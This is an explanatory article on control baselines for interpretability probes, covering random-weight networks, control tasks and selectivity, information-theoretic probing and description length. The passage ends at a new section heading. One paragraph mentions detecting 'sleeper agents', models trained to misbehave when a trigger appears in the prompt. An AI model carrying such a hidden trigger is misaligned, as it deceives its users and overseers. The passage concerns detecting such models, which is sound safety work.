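# Control baselines for interpretability probes, and how to test whether a discovered feature is meaningful

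## Why does a discovered feature need a control?

Interpretability research studies what information a neural network carries and how that information shapes its output. Researchers often record the numbers a network computes while it processes text, analyze them, and report that they contain a feature, meaning some property of the text such as its sentiment, its grammar, or whether it is true. The same analyses also find features in networks that have learned nothing, so researchers need a control, which is a comparison that shows whether a given result could have appeared without any learning.

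### Activations and how researchers read them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and several thousand in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, every layer adds two things to a token's vector. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network in its own right, transforms each vector separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector at layer $\ell$ as

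$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention module has made its addition. The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's activation at that layer. For a whole sentence, researchers often average the activations of its tokens or take the activation of the last one.

Suppose a researcher has a thousand sentences from film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable, and has stored a model's activation $h$ for each sentence at one layer. Each activation is a vector of several hundred numbers. A single one of these numbers will rarely track sentiment cleanly, because individual units tend to respond to several unrelated things. So the researcher looks for a direction, a vector $a$ with as many entries as $h$, for which the dot product $a \cdot h$ is high on favourable sentences and low on unfavourable ones.

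A linear probe learns such a direction from labels. It computes $a \cdot h + b$ and converts it into a probability. Training adjusts $a$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels on, say, eight hundred of the sentences. The probe's score is its accuracy on the other two hundred. The network itself does not change. A cruder method, difference in means, uses the average favourable activation minus the average unfavourable one as the direction.

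Clustering works without labels. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of methods for finding features, includes a version that splits activations into two groups so that each activation is as close as possible to the centre of its group. A researcher who then reads the sentences might notice that one group is mostly praise. A sparse autoencoder also needs no labels. It rebuilds each activation from a few active units, called latents, drawn from a very large set. The sparse autoencoders in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) had eight times as many latents as the activation has numbers, used 32 of them at a time, and recovered 93 to 99% of the variance in the activations of two small language models. To name a latent, a researcher looks at the text on which it is most active. One that responds to "superb" and "wonderful" might be named "praise".

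Two-way clustering returns two clusters from any set of points, and a sparse autoencoder returns a full set of latents from any network. A probe, unlike these methods, can fail by scoring no better than chance, but a score above chance has more than one possible cause.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

The best-known warning about this comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. The salmon came from a fish market, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. Functional MRI tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and a standard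 analysis tests each voxel for a difference between the photograph periods and the rest periods. In the salmon, 16 of 8,064 voxels passed at p < 0.001, some of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

At a threshold of 0.001, about one voxel in a thousand passes by chance when there is no real effect, so 8,064 tests should yield about eight false hits. Neighbouring voxels also tend to vary together, so the false hits clump and look like a brain region. Statisticians have two standard corrections. One limits the chance of even a single false hit across all the tests; its simplest form, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The other limits the expected share of false hits among all hits. Bennett and colleagues applied a correction of each type and no voxel survived, even when they relaxed the limit to 0.25. Every major software package offered these corrections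 at the time, but when Bennett and colleagues published the full study, they reported that only 193 of the 260 relevant articles from 2008 in *NeuroImage* had used one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a language model. In place of the salmon, it uses BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, with the learned weights replaced by random ones so nothing it computes can reflect training on text. The experiment feeds it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averages the activations over each sentence. It then finds the principal components of each layer, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, and correlates each one with the sentiment label. Several of these correlations are statistically significant at p < 0.05. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicts sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

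The paper calls this the easy case because a correction for multiple comparisons removes the correlations. At a threshold of 0.05, a hundred tests on pure noise give about five false positives. The correction was deliberately left out of the experiment to show the results of an uncorrected analysis.

The probe probably succeeds because a network with random weights still preserves information about the words in a sentence. A sentence with "awful" in it produces a different vector from a sentence with "superb", and a probe trained on labels can learn which vectors go with which label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this explanation for a similar result on parts of speech, and it very likely holds for sentiment too. If so, the probe has found real information about the sentences, and correcting for the number of tests will not remove the result. The mistake would be to conclude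 that the network has learned sentiment because a probe can read sentiment from it.

### Four claims that "meaningful" runs together

When researchers call a feature meaningful, they may be asserting any of these:

1. A probe or a similar tool can read the property from the activations.
2. Training put it there.
3. It is not a familiar property under another name.
4. The network uses it to produce its output.

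The quantity a study measures and the quantity its claim is about can be different, and each needs its own evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between the two as one of the field's basic failure modes.

Readability is the easiest property to establish, but even that depends on the probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a tool is needed to extract it. A linear probe's failure therefore does not show that the information is missing. Success is just as hard to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering requires a comparison, because the score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network. A flexible probe may have memorised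 which words carry which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random.

A probe's success at reading a property from a model's activations is not evidence that the model learned that property in training. Probes on every layer of a trained BERT classified sentiment far better than chance, but in a test with 1,000 sentences, none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of the model.

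Even a feature that comes from training may not represent what its name suggests. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) examined methods that search a model's activations, without labels, for a direction that separates what the model "knows" to be true from what it "knows" to be false. When each prompt gave a film review and proposed a sentiment for it, the methods did well at identifying the correct sentiment. But when one of two irrelevant words, "banana" or "shed", was added at random to the end of each prompt, the methods separated the prompts by that word instead. They had been finding whatever distinction was most prominent in the activations, which in the original prompts happened to match the right answer.

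Researchers most often take for granted that the model uses the feature a probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained networks on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes could still recover it from the activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a starker case in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although probes on those tokens recovered little about the count. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the information. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026)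 traced the internal features that produce a probe's score in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and found that they mostly differ from the features that drive the text the models generate.

Direct evidence that a model uses a feature requires an intervention. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment on an older, recurrent language model in which researchers trained a probe for whether a verb should be singular or plural, then altered the activations the probe had identified. The model's accuracy on verb agreement improved. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) ran a similar test on sentiment, the running example. It started with a glowing film review and added increasingly large negative multiples of a sentiment direction to the activations. The model's continuations grew steadily more hostile while remaining mostly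 coherent. Sentiment can be read from that model's activations and affects its output, but it is also a very familiar property, so evidence that a model uses a feature does not show that the feature is novel.

Researchers use the word "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition, whereas many researchers who use probes apply it to anything a probe can read. Not every purpose requires all four claims. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector's direction came from a few prompts unrelated to the misbehaviour, and it ranked triggered inputs above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. Readability is enough for an alarm if it holds up on new inputs, but explaining why the model misbehaves would require much more.

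### Positive controls, negative controls and control features

Laboratory scientists have long dealt with the same problem by running cases whose answer they know in advance. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) gives the example of a screen for compounds that stop bacteria from growing a protective film. Some wells on each plate receive no compound, so the film should grow there. Others receive an antibiotic known to block it completely. If the film fails to grow in the first set of wells or grows in the second, the results for the new compounds may be worthless, even if they look good.

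The wells without a compound are a negative control, a case built to lack the effect, so a sound method must find nothing there. The dead salmon and the untrained BERT are also negative controls. The wells with the antibiotic are a positive control, where the effect is known to be present and a working method must find it. Researchers need both, because a method that never finds anything passes every negative control. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* expresses the two controls as rates, the share of empty candidates that a test accepts and the share of genuine candidates that it accepts. In the paper's physics example, a common test checks whether a simplified description of a physical system predicts its own future. An empty description that maps every state of the system to zero predicts its own future perfectly, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

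A control is more useful the more closely it matches the real case. In vaccine research, *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series* advises choosing control comparisons in which any bias of the main study is likely to appear as well. For the sentiment probe, that means training a control probe in the same way, on the same sentences and layer, with only the supposed source of the result removed. The control can use an untrained network, which removes what the network learned, or random labels, which remove the link between sentence and sentiment. Neither control tests whether the network uses the information the probe reads.

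*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows that a method can pass its negative controls and still leave many of its findings unconfirmed. The paper matched each sparse autoencoder latent with the next token most over-represented where the latent is active, and accepted the match if the token was more than four times as common there as elsewhere. This test rejected all 16 empty candidates, which included random directions and latents that were almost never active. The paper then took strongly matched latents, subtracted each one's contribution from the activations, and checked whether the model got worse at predicting the matched token in particular. It did for 45% of them, against 0.5% of comparison latents with similar activity. The match was therefore informative, but the intervention did not support it for more than half of the latents. Some of those may have effects that the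 intervention was too blunt to detect. The paper also acknowledges that the empty candidates were fairly easy to reject.

Interpretability studies need control features. A control feature is a known property of the text, such as part of speech, sentiment or sentence length, that researchers measure alongside the feature they claim to have found. Syntax and sentiment are the usual choices. Simple methods can detect both in trained language models, so they serve as positive controls. If a new clustering method recovers neither part of speech nor sentiment from such a model, it lacks power, and its failure to find something subtler, such as irony, is not evidence that irony is missing from the model.

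Known features such as sentiment are the first alternative explanations to test for a new discovery. Suppose a researcher clusters sentences from film reviews and names one cluster "sincerity", but nine in ten of its sentences are favourable. The cluster may still track sincerity, since sincere reviews might be more favourable. To find out, the researcher has to look only at favourable sentences. If the cluster no longer separates the sincere ones from the rest, the method found sentiment.

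Passing this check rules out only the alternative explanations that the researcher thought to measure. In the banana and shed experiment, a comparison with sentiment would have correctly shown that the direction was not sentiment, but anyone who did not know about the added words might still have mistaken it for a discovery.

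## How do we know the probe did not simply learn the task itself?

A flexible probe can score well by memorising the usual label for each word. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, most English words have the same tag nearly every time they occur. "The" is a determiner, and "dog" is almost always a noun. If the word can be identified from the activations, a probe that has memorised each word's usual tag will do well on new sentences, even if the network represents nothing about grammar.

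Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's ability to learn a task itself by giving it a control task. They keep the activations and the probe's design but replace the real labels with random ones that a probe can reliably get right only by memorising, then see how well it does.

### Building a control task

The construction depends on the difference between a word type and a word token. A type is an entry in the vocabulary, such as "dog", and a token is one occurrence of it in a text. For parts of speech, the steps are:

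1. Take the label set of the real task. Hewitt and Liang used the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, an annotated corpus of English.
2. Draw one label at random for each word type. They drew each tag in proportion to its frequency in the corpus, so common tags stayed common.
3. Give that label to every token of the type, whatever the sentence around it.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations with these labels, and score it on held-out sentences.

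Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}.$$

Each word's control label is drawn at random, so the word's meaning and grammar don't predict it. "Dog" and "cat" may receive different labels. The probe therefore has to identify the word from its activation and match it to a memorized label.

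Even a perfect memoriser scores below 100%, because it has to guess the labels of words that did not occur in training. Suppose a share $u$ of the test tokens are unseen words, and the most common label covers a share $m$ of those tokens. The best strategy is to recall the label of every known word and guess the most common label for the rest, which gives an accuracy of $1 - u(1-m)$. If $u$ is 3% and $m$ is 15%, the maximum accuracy is about 97.5%.

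Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edges, the links in a grammatical tree that join each word to its parent. In "the dog sleeps", "the" attaches to "dog" and "dog" attaches to "sleeps". The probe must pick the parent's position, and the number of possible positions varies with sentence length, so the task can't give each word type a fixed random position. It instead assigns each word type one of three rules with equal probability: its tokens always attach to themselves, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

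### An example with five words

Suppose the vocabulary has five words and there are three tags. The training text is "the dogs walk" and "cats love the dogs". The test sentence is "the cats love the walk".

| Word type | Real tag in training | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
| dogs | noun | noun |
| cats | noun | verb |
| walk | verb | determiner |
| love | verb | determiner |

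A probe that is only a lookup table stores each word's training label. It labels all five test tokens correctly on the control task but only four on the real task, because it stored "walk" as a verb and the test sentence uses it as a noun. Its selectivity is therefore 80 − 100 = −20 points.

A probe that cannot tell one noun from another but reads part of speech perfectly from the activation gets all five real tags right. On the control task, its best strategy is to give each part of speech the control label it had most often in training, which is "verb" for determiners, "noun" for nouns and "determiner" for verbs. Those labels are correct for "love" and both tokens of "the" but wrong for "cats" and "walk", so the probe scores 60% and its selectivity is 40 points. A control accuracy well above chance does not by itself prove memorisation, since a few very frequent words can make up most of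 a category.

### Why the labels belong to types

A simpler control would shuffle the labels over individual tokens, so that "the" might be a verb in one sentence and a noun in the next. What a probe learned in training would then be no help on the test sentences, and every probe, however large, would score at chance. Subtracting that same chance score from every probe's accuracy would leave their ranking unchanged, so the control could not show which probes memorise.

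In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained a probe with 100 hidden units to predict whether two countries share a border from a model's representations of their names. As a control, they permuted the labels at random. Control accuracy stayed between 0.49 and 0.52 across six models, so the selectivity of 0.30 to 0.37 (real accuracy minus control accuracy) is close to what subtracting chance accuracy of 0.5 would give. A probe could beat chance on this task by learning which countries have many neighbours, such as Russia, and which have none, such as Iceland, and the permuted labels would not detect this. A stricter control would assign each country another country's position on the map, along with that country's number of neighbours.

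The same study adapts selectivity to numerical answers, such as a city's coordinates, by measuring the share of the control error that the real probe removes:

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

The best value for city coordinates was 0.67, from Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector. The probes' average errors were still thousands of kilometres, so a probe can greatly outperform a random control but locate cities poorly.

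Token-level shuffling is still worth running because it can expose a leak between training and test data, or a score that comes from one label being much more common. But it does not measure a probe's capacity to memorise.

### What the control revealed about ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from recurrent networks. Besides a linear probe with one direction for each tag, they trained a one-hidden-layer probe, which first computes 1,000 intermediate values, sets the negative ones to zero, and scores the tags from the result. On ELMo's first contextual layer, they report these accuracies in percent:

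| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the 1,000-unit probe have nearly the same accuracy. But the larger one can learn an arbitrary label for nearly every word, so its accuracy of 97.3 is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. It scores 21.5 points worse than the linear probe under the type-level control, but would have scored 0.1 points better under a token-level shuffle.

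Dropout, which sets a random share of values to zero during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple at the time. At a rate of 0.4, it slightly lowered the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions. A penalty on large weights helped too, but only at certain strengths, which researchers would have to find by trial.

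The results for dependency edges were less reassuring. Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe for this task is bilinear, which means it scores each candidate parent by multiplying the two words' activations through a single matrix. It reached 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, a selectivity of 6.6, which rose to 16.7 with dropout. The one-hidden-layer probe reached 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, so it learned arbitrary attachments slightly better than grammatical ones. Yet its higher accuracy on the real task may mean that the activations contain some syntactic information that the bilinear probe cannot read. Hewitt and Liang therefore do not recommend always choosing the most selective probe.

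Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Earlier studies had found that probes read parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe did too, with accuracies of 97.2 and 96.6. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0, because control accuracy fell from 71.2 on the first layer to 65.2 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there use it to gain accuracy. They say that selectivity is higher on the second layer for all probes, but their bilinear probe for dependency edges had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

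Selectivity is hard to compare across studies. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) applied the control to RoBERTa, a transformer, using a probe that also had one hidden layer. The probe scored 96% on parts of speech and 63% on the control, so its selectivity was 33 points, compared with 4.5 for the comparable probe on ELMo. But the two studies used different models, corpora and numbers of tags (17 in the RoBERTa study). Starace and colleagues also trained the control probe for only as many steps as the real one. If memorising takes longer than learning a rule, this limit lowers the control accuracy and makes the probe look more selective.

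### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between "the activations encode the property" and "the probe learned the task". They argue that probing should estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing an activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

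Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. The probe assigns probabilities $q$ to the labels, and its average loss, the cross-entropy, is

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, $p$, and is never negative. A weak probe therefore underestimates the information in the activations, and a better probe brings the estimate closer to the truth. On this account researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, and limiting a probe to make it more selective only worsens the measurement.

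Pimentel and colleagues note that, by this argument, a perfect probe would reveal facts about English and nothing specific to the network. Two different sentences will practically never produce identical activations, so in principle the activations determine the sentence. Processing the sentence cannot add information, so the activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does.

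They still want a baseline, and propose a control function. It leaves the labels alone and replaces each activation with something poorer, $c(R)$, for instance a fixed vector for the word that ignores the rest of the sentence. The gain is the information that the substitution removes:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT over fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT improved on fastText in only five languages. The gain was 0.16 bits in English, or 4.4% of the total uncertainty about the tag, and −0.13 bits in Turkish. The true gain cannot be negative, so the Turkish value must come from a probe that fitted BERT's activations less well than it fitted the word vectors. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation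 between two words, the estimated gain was positive in every language but never exceeded about 12%. A word's identity seems to account for most of what these probes detect, which is why memorisation is a serious rival explanation.

They also object that the control task removes ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same control label. They add that the task's ideal solution is a lookup table, which makes it nothing like a linguistic task. They also argue that memorisation is part of knowing a language, because speakers have to learn words one by one, so it is unclear why researchers should penalise it.

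The last objection confuses the network's memory with the probe's. Speakers do memorise words, and a network might too, but a control task tests memorisation by the probe, which the researcher added after the network's training had ended. The lookup table is also less of a problem than it appears, because a pure memoriser should be able to pass a test of memorisation. The loss of ambiguity is a real mismatch. It makes the control easier than the real task in one respect, which can push selectivity below zero, as in the five-word example.

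The two sides also disagree about what a probe's errors show. Hewitt and Liang found that their one-hidden-layer probe often tagged "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, though the corpus labels it singular. They suspect that the probe combined separate signs of being plural and being a proper noun, which a linear probe is less able to do. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe was more accurate overall and that such errors call for an even better probe. Accuracy cannot settle this, because a probe may predict the labels well even if it combines information in ways the network never does.

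Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction with Pimentel and colleagues' own equations. Rearranging them gives

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

A probe can have a low loss because the activations contain a lot of information about the label or because the probe fits the true probabilities closely, and we can't tell from the loss alone how much each contributes. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent, because both subtract a second loss, which cancels part of the probe's error and leaves errors of almost the same form.

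Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. This holds when researchers draw a label for each token, but not when they draw one for each word type, because the activation reveals the word and the word determines the label. Then $I(C;R)$ equals $H(C)$ for the control label $C$, so the two terms cancel in the control loss and leave only the KL term. The loss now measures how poorly the probe memorises the label assigned to each word. Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure this memorisation, which a control function does not do.

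The experimental evidence that selectivity and gain are equivalent is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes in more than 10,000 configurations on English, French and Spanish and found rank correlations between the two criteria of 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They call this high agreement because correlations between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion were about as low, at 0.06 to 0.18. Correlations this small suggest that the choice of criterion will often change which probe ranks highest, although Belinkov repeats the conclusion that the two are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

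### Measuring effort with description length

Pimentel and colleagues concede that a network may make information easier to extract even though it adds none, which their account leaves out. They urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly. Voita and Titov (2020) offer such a definition in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They measure how many bits it takes to communicate all the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that needs a long list of exceptions has a higher total.

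One of their two methods, the online code, works as follows. A sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. They agree in advance on the probe's design, its starting weights and its training procedure. The sender transmits the first small block of labels at full cost, $\log_2 K$ bits for each label when there are $K$ possible ones. Both sides then train the same probe on that block. The sender uses its predictions to encode the next block, paying $-\log_2 p$ bits for a label to which the probe gave probability $p$. A label predicted with probability 0.5 costs one bit, and one predicted with probability 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length is

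$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels, and $\theta_i$ for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. In Voita and Titov's experiments the first block was 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubled at each step. A probe that finds a simple rule early saves bits on every later block. A memoriser keeps meeting new words and goes on paying for them.

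Their other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly. Its length is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[D(\theta)\right],$$

where $D(\theta)$ is the number of bits it takes to send all the labels using a probe with weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that the two sides fix in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. Weights that have to be specified precisely cost more. The method also removes units that the probe does not need, so researchers can inspect how large a probe each task required.

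Voita and Titov ran both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task with a probe of two hidden layers. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without context, the online code needed 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones, compared with roughly 5,100 for a code that treats every tag as equally likely. After pruning, the last two layers of the probe had 33 and 49 units for the real task and 214 and 137 for the control. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's lowest layer represents the random labels better than the grammar, since the probe scored 96.3% on the control task and 93.7% on the real one.

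Description length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the choice of probe. Of ten probes of different sizes and depths at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real labels. In the higher layers, changing the random seed alone could reverse which set of labels had the higher accuracy, while the code lengths remained clearly different.

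The measure does not always agree with selectivity. For parts of speech, the online code was shorter on ELMo's first contextual layer (96 kilobits) than on its second (115), although the second is more selective. These results can both be right. Part of speech is easier to learn from the first layer, perhaps partly because word identity is easier to read there. The control code rose from 515 kilobits on the first layer to 717 on the second, which fits Hewitt and Liang's explanation. Reporting only the code length for the real task would miss this.

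### Control accuracy depends on the activations too

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this claim on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. If the claim were true, replacing GPT-2's weights with random ones should not change a probe's control accuracy.

They compared two ordinary probes with a method that trains no separate classifier. Instead, it learns a set of vectors to place before the input, leaves the model's own weights unchanged, and reads the answer from the model's next-token prediction. All three methods did much worse on the control task when the model was random:

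| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 35.8 |

The probe has to learn which label goes with which word, but it depends on the activations to tell the words apart, and training GPT-2 evidently makes that easier. Training a model can also lower control accuracy. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the linear probe's control accuracy was about 75.7% on an untrained recurrent network and 71.2% on ELMo's first layer. However, that untrained network received word vectors from the trained ELMo, whereas Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2's weights.

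This can make selectivity misleading. Prompting had the lowest selectivity on the trained GPT-2, 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe, so by this measure it would seem the method most prone to learning the task by itself. Yet on the random model it tagged real parts of speech with only 13.1% accuracy, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that prompting learns the least by itself. But prompting may instead rely on the whole trained network, even to memorise the control task, and so fail when the weights are random. If so, there is no clear way to say what the method learns "by itself".

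The finding weakens the strict reading of the control task but not its main use, which is comparing probes. When two ordinary probes read the same activations, word identity is equally available to both, so a difference in control accuracy reflects the probes. When researchers compare layers or networks, the difference may come from the activations, so they should report control accuracy beside selectivity. Hewitt and Liang already assume that activations can affect control accuracy, because they attribute its drop between the two ELMo layers to how easily a probe can identify words.

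### Controls for data other than words

Word types are a convenient basis for a control because the same words recur in training and test sentences. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend the idea to properties of whole sentences. A film-review sentence rarely occurs twice, so giving each sentence a random label would amount to the token-level shuffle. The control has to be based on something else that recurs and that a probe could use as a shortcut. If the data contain many sentences about each film, the probe might identify the film and predict the label from whether reviewers liked it. A suitable control task would then give each film a random label.

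Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the method to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They took the activation at each token of the written reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the same model had to answer the same question immediately. If the second run gave the correct answer, they labelled the activation a success. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation alone. They did this for 25 tasks on two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and always tested the probe on questions held out from training.

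The probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.84 on LLaMA and 0.80 on Qwen. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is chance. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far into the text an activation occurs. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this obvious shortcut.

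The origin control gives every activation at the same token position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang do for every occurrence of a word type, and keeps the overall share of successes unchanged. A probe can do well only by identifying the position and memorising its label. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. This preserves each position's true success rate but removes the link between labels and particular questions, so a probe can beat chance only by learning which positions tend to succeed.

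| | Real task, mean AUROC | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within-position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that probes can read position from these activations to some extent, but the within-position control shows that position helps little in predicting the real labels and so explains only a small part of the probes' success. Shuffling labels within each position is far more informative than shuffling them all at once, which would also have destroyed the relation between position and the labels.

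Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but averages can hide individual failures. The probe for Qwen detected almost nothing on a task about judging causes, with an AUROC of 0.52, an origin selectivity of −0.02 and a within-position selectivity of 0.04. A small positive selectivity should therefore not count as a detection.

A probe could also predict success by recognising easy questions, without using information specific to a particular step of the reasoning. It would still pass both controls, because both break the link between a question and its labels. Shuffling the labels among the activations of each question, so that every question keeps its own success rate, would measure how much of the score comes from recognising easy questions.

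## How much can be read from a network with random weights?

A probe that passes its control task has read something from the activations, but that information may have come straight from the input text, which a network can pass on without having learned anything. To find out what training contributed, researchers run the same probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights, and measure how much better it does on the trained network.

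### Why random layers preserve their input

Consider a layer that does nothing but multiply an activation $h$ by a random square matrix $W$. Such a matrix is invertible with probability 1. If a probe with direction $a$ separates favourable from unfavourable sentences before the layer, then a probe with direction $(W^{-1})^\top a$ separates them equally well after it, because

$$\left((W^{-1})^\top a\right) \cdot (W h) = a \cdot h.$$

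The layer has moved the information to a different direction, and a probe trained on the new activations can find it there.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, such as setting negative values to zero. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) argues that random networks of this kind still preserve the geometry of their data well enough to recover the input. It also claims that the distance between two inputs shrinks more when the angle between them is small. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, agree that random projections preserve distances with high probability but argue that small angles lead to less shrinkage. Two extreme cases support their claim about angles. Suppose the weights are scaled so that multiplication alone preserves distances on average. For two nearly identical inputs, about half the units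 are positive on both and the rest are zero on both, so about half the squared distance survives. For two opposite inputs, only a quarter survives, but the inputs remain distinct in both cases.

Transformers also preserve their input because each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the original vector remains part of the sum even after many random layers.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a left-to-right transformer has random weights and smooth nonlinear steps, any two different prompts have different activations at their last token, with probability 1. The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability 0 of hitting. So it is enough to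 find one setting of the weights that separates the prompts, such as one where an attention head copies the first differing token to the last position.

Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that ordinary training preserves this property, so in principle trained and random networks both retain the whole prompt. The theorem does not show that a linear probe can read any particular property of the prompt, since two activations can be different but extremely close. Training can change how easily a probe reads such a property, and measuring that change requires an experiment.

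### Early experiments with untrained encoders

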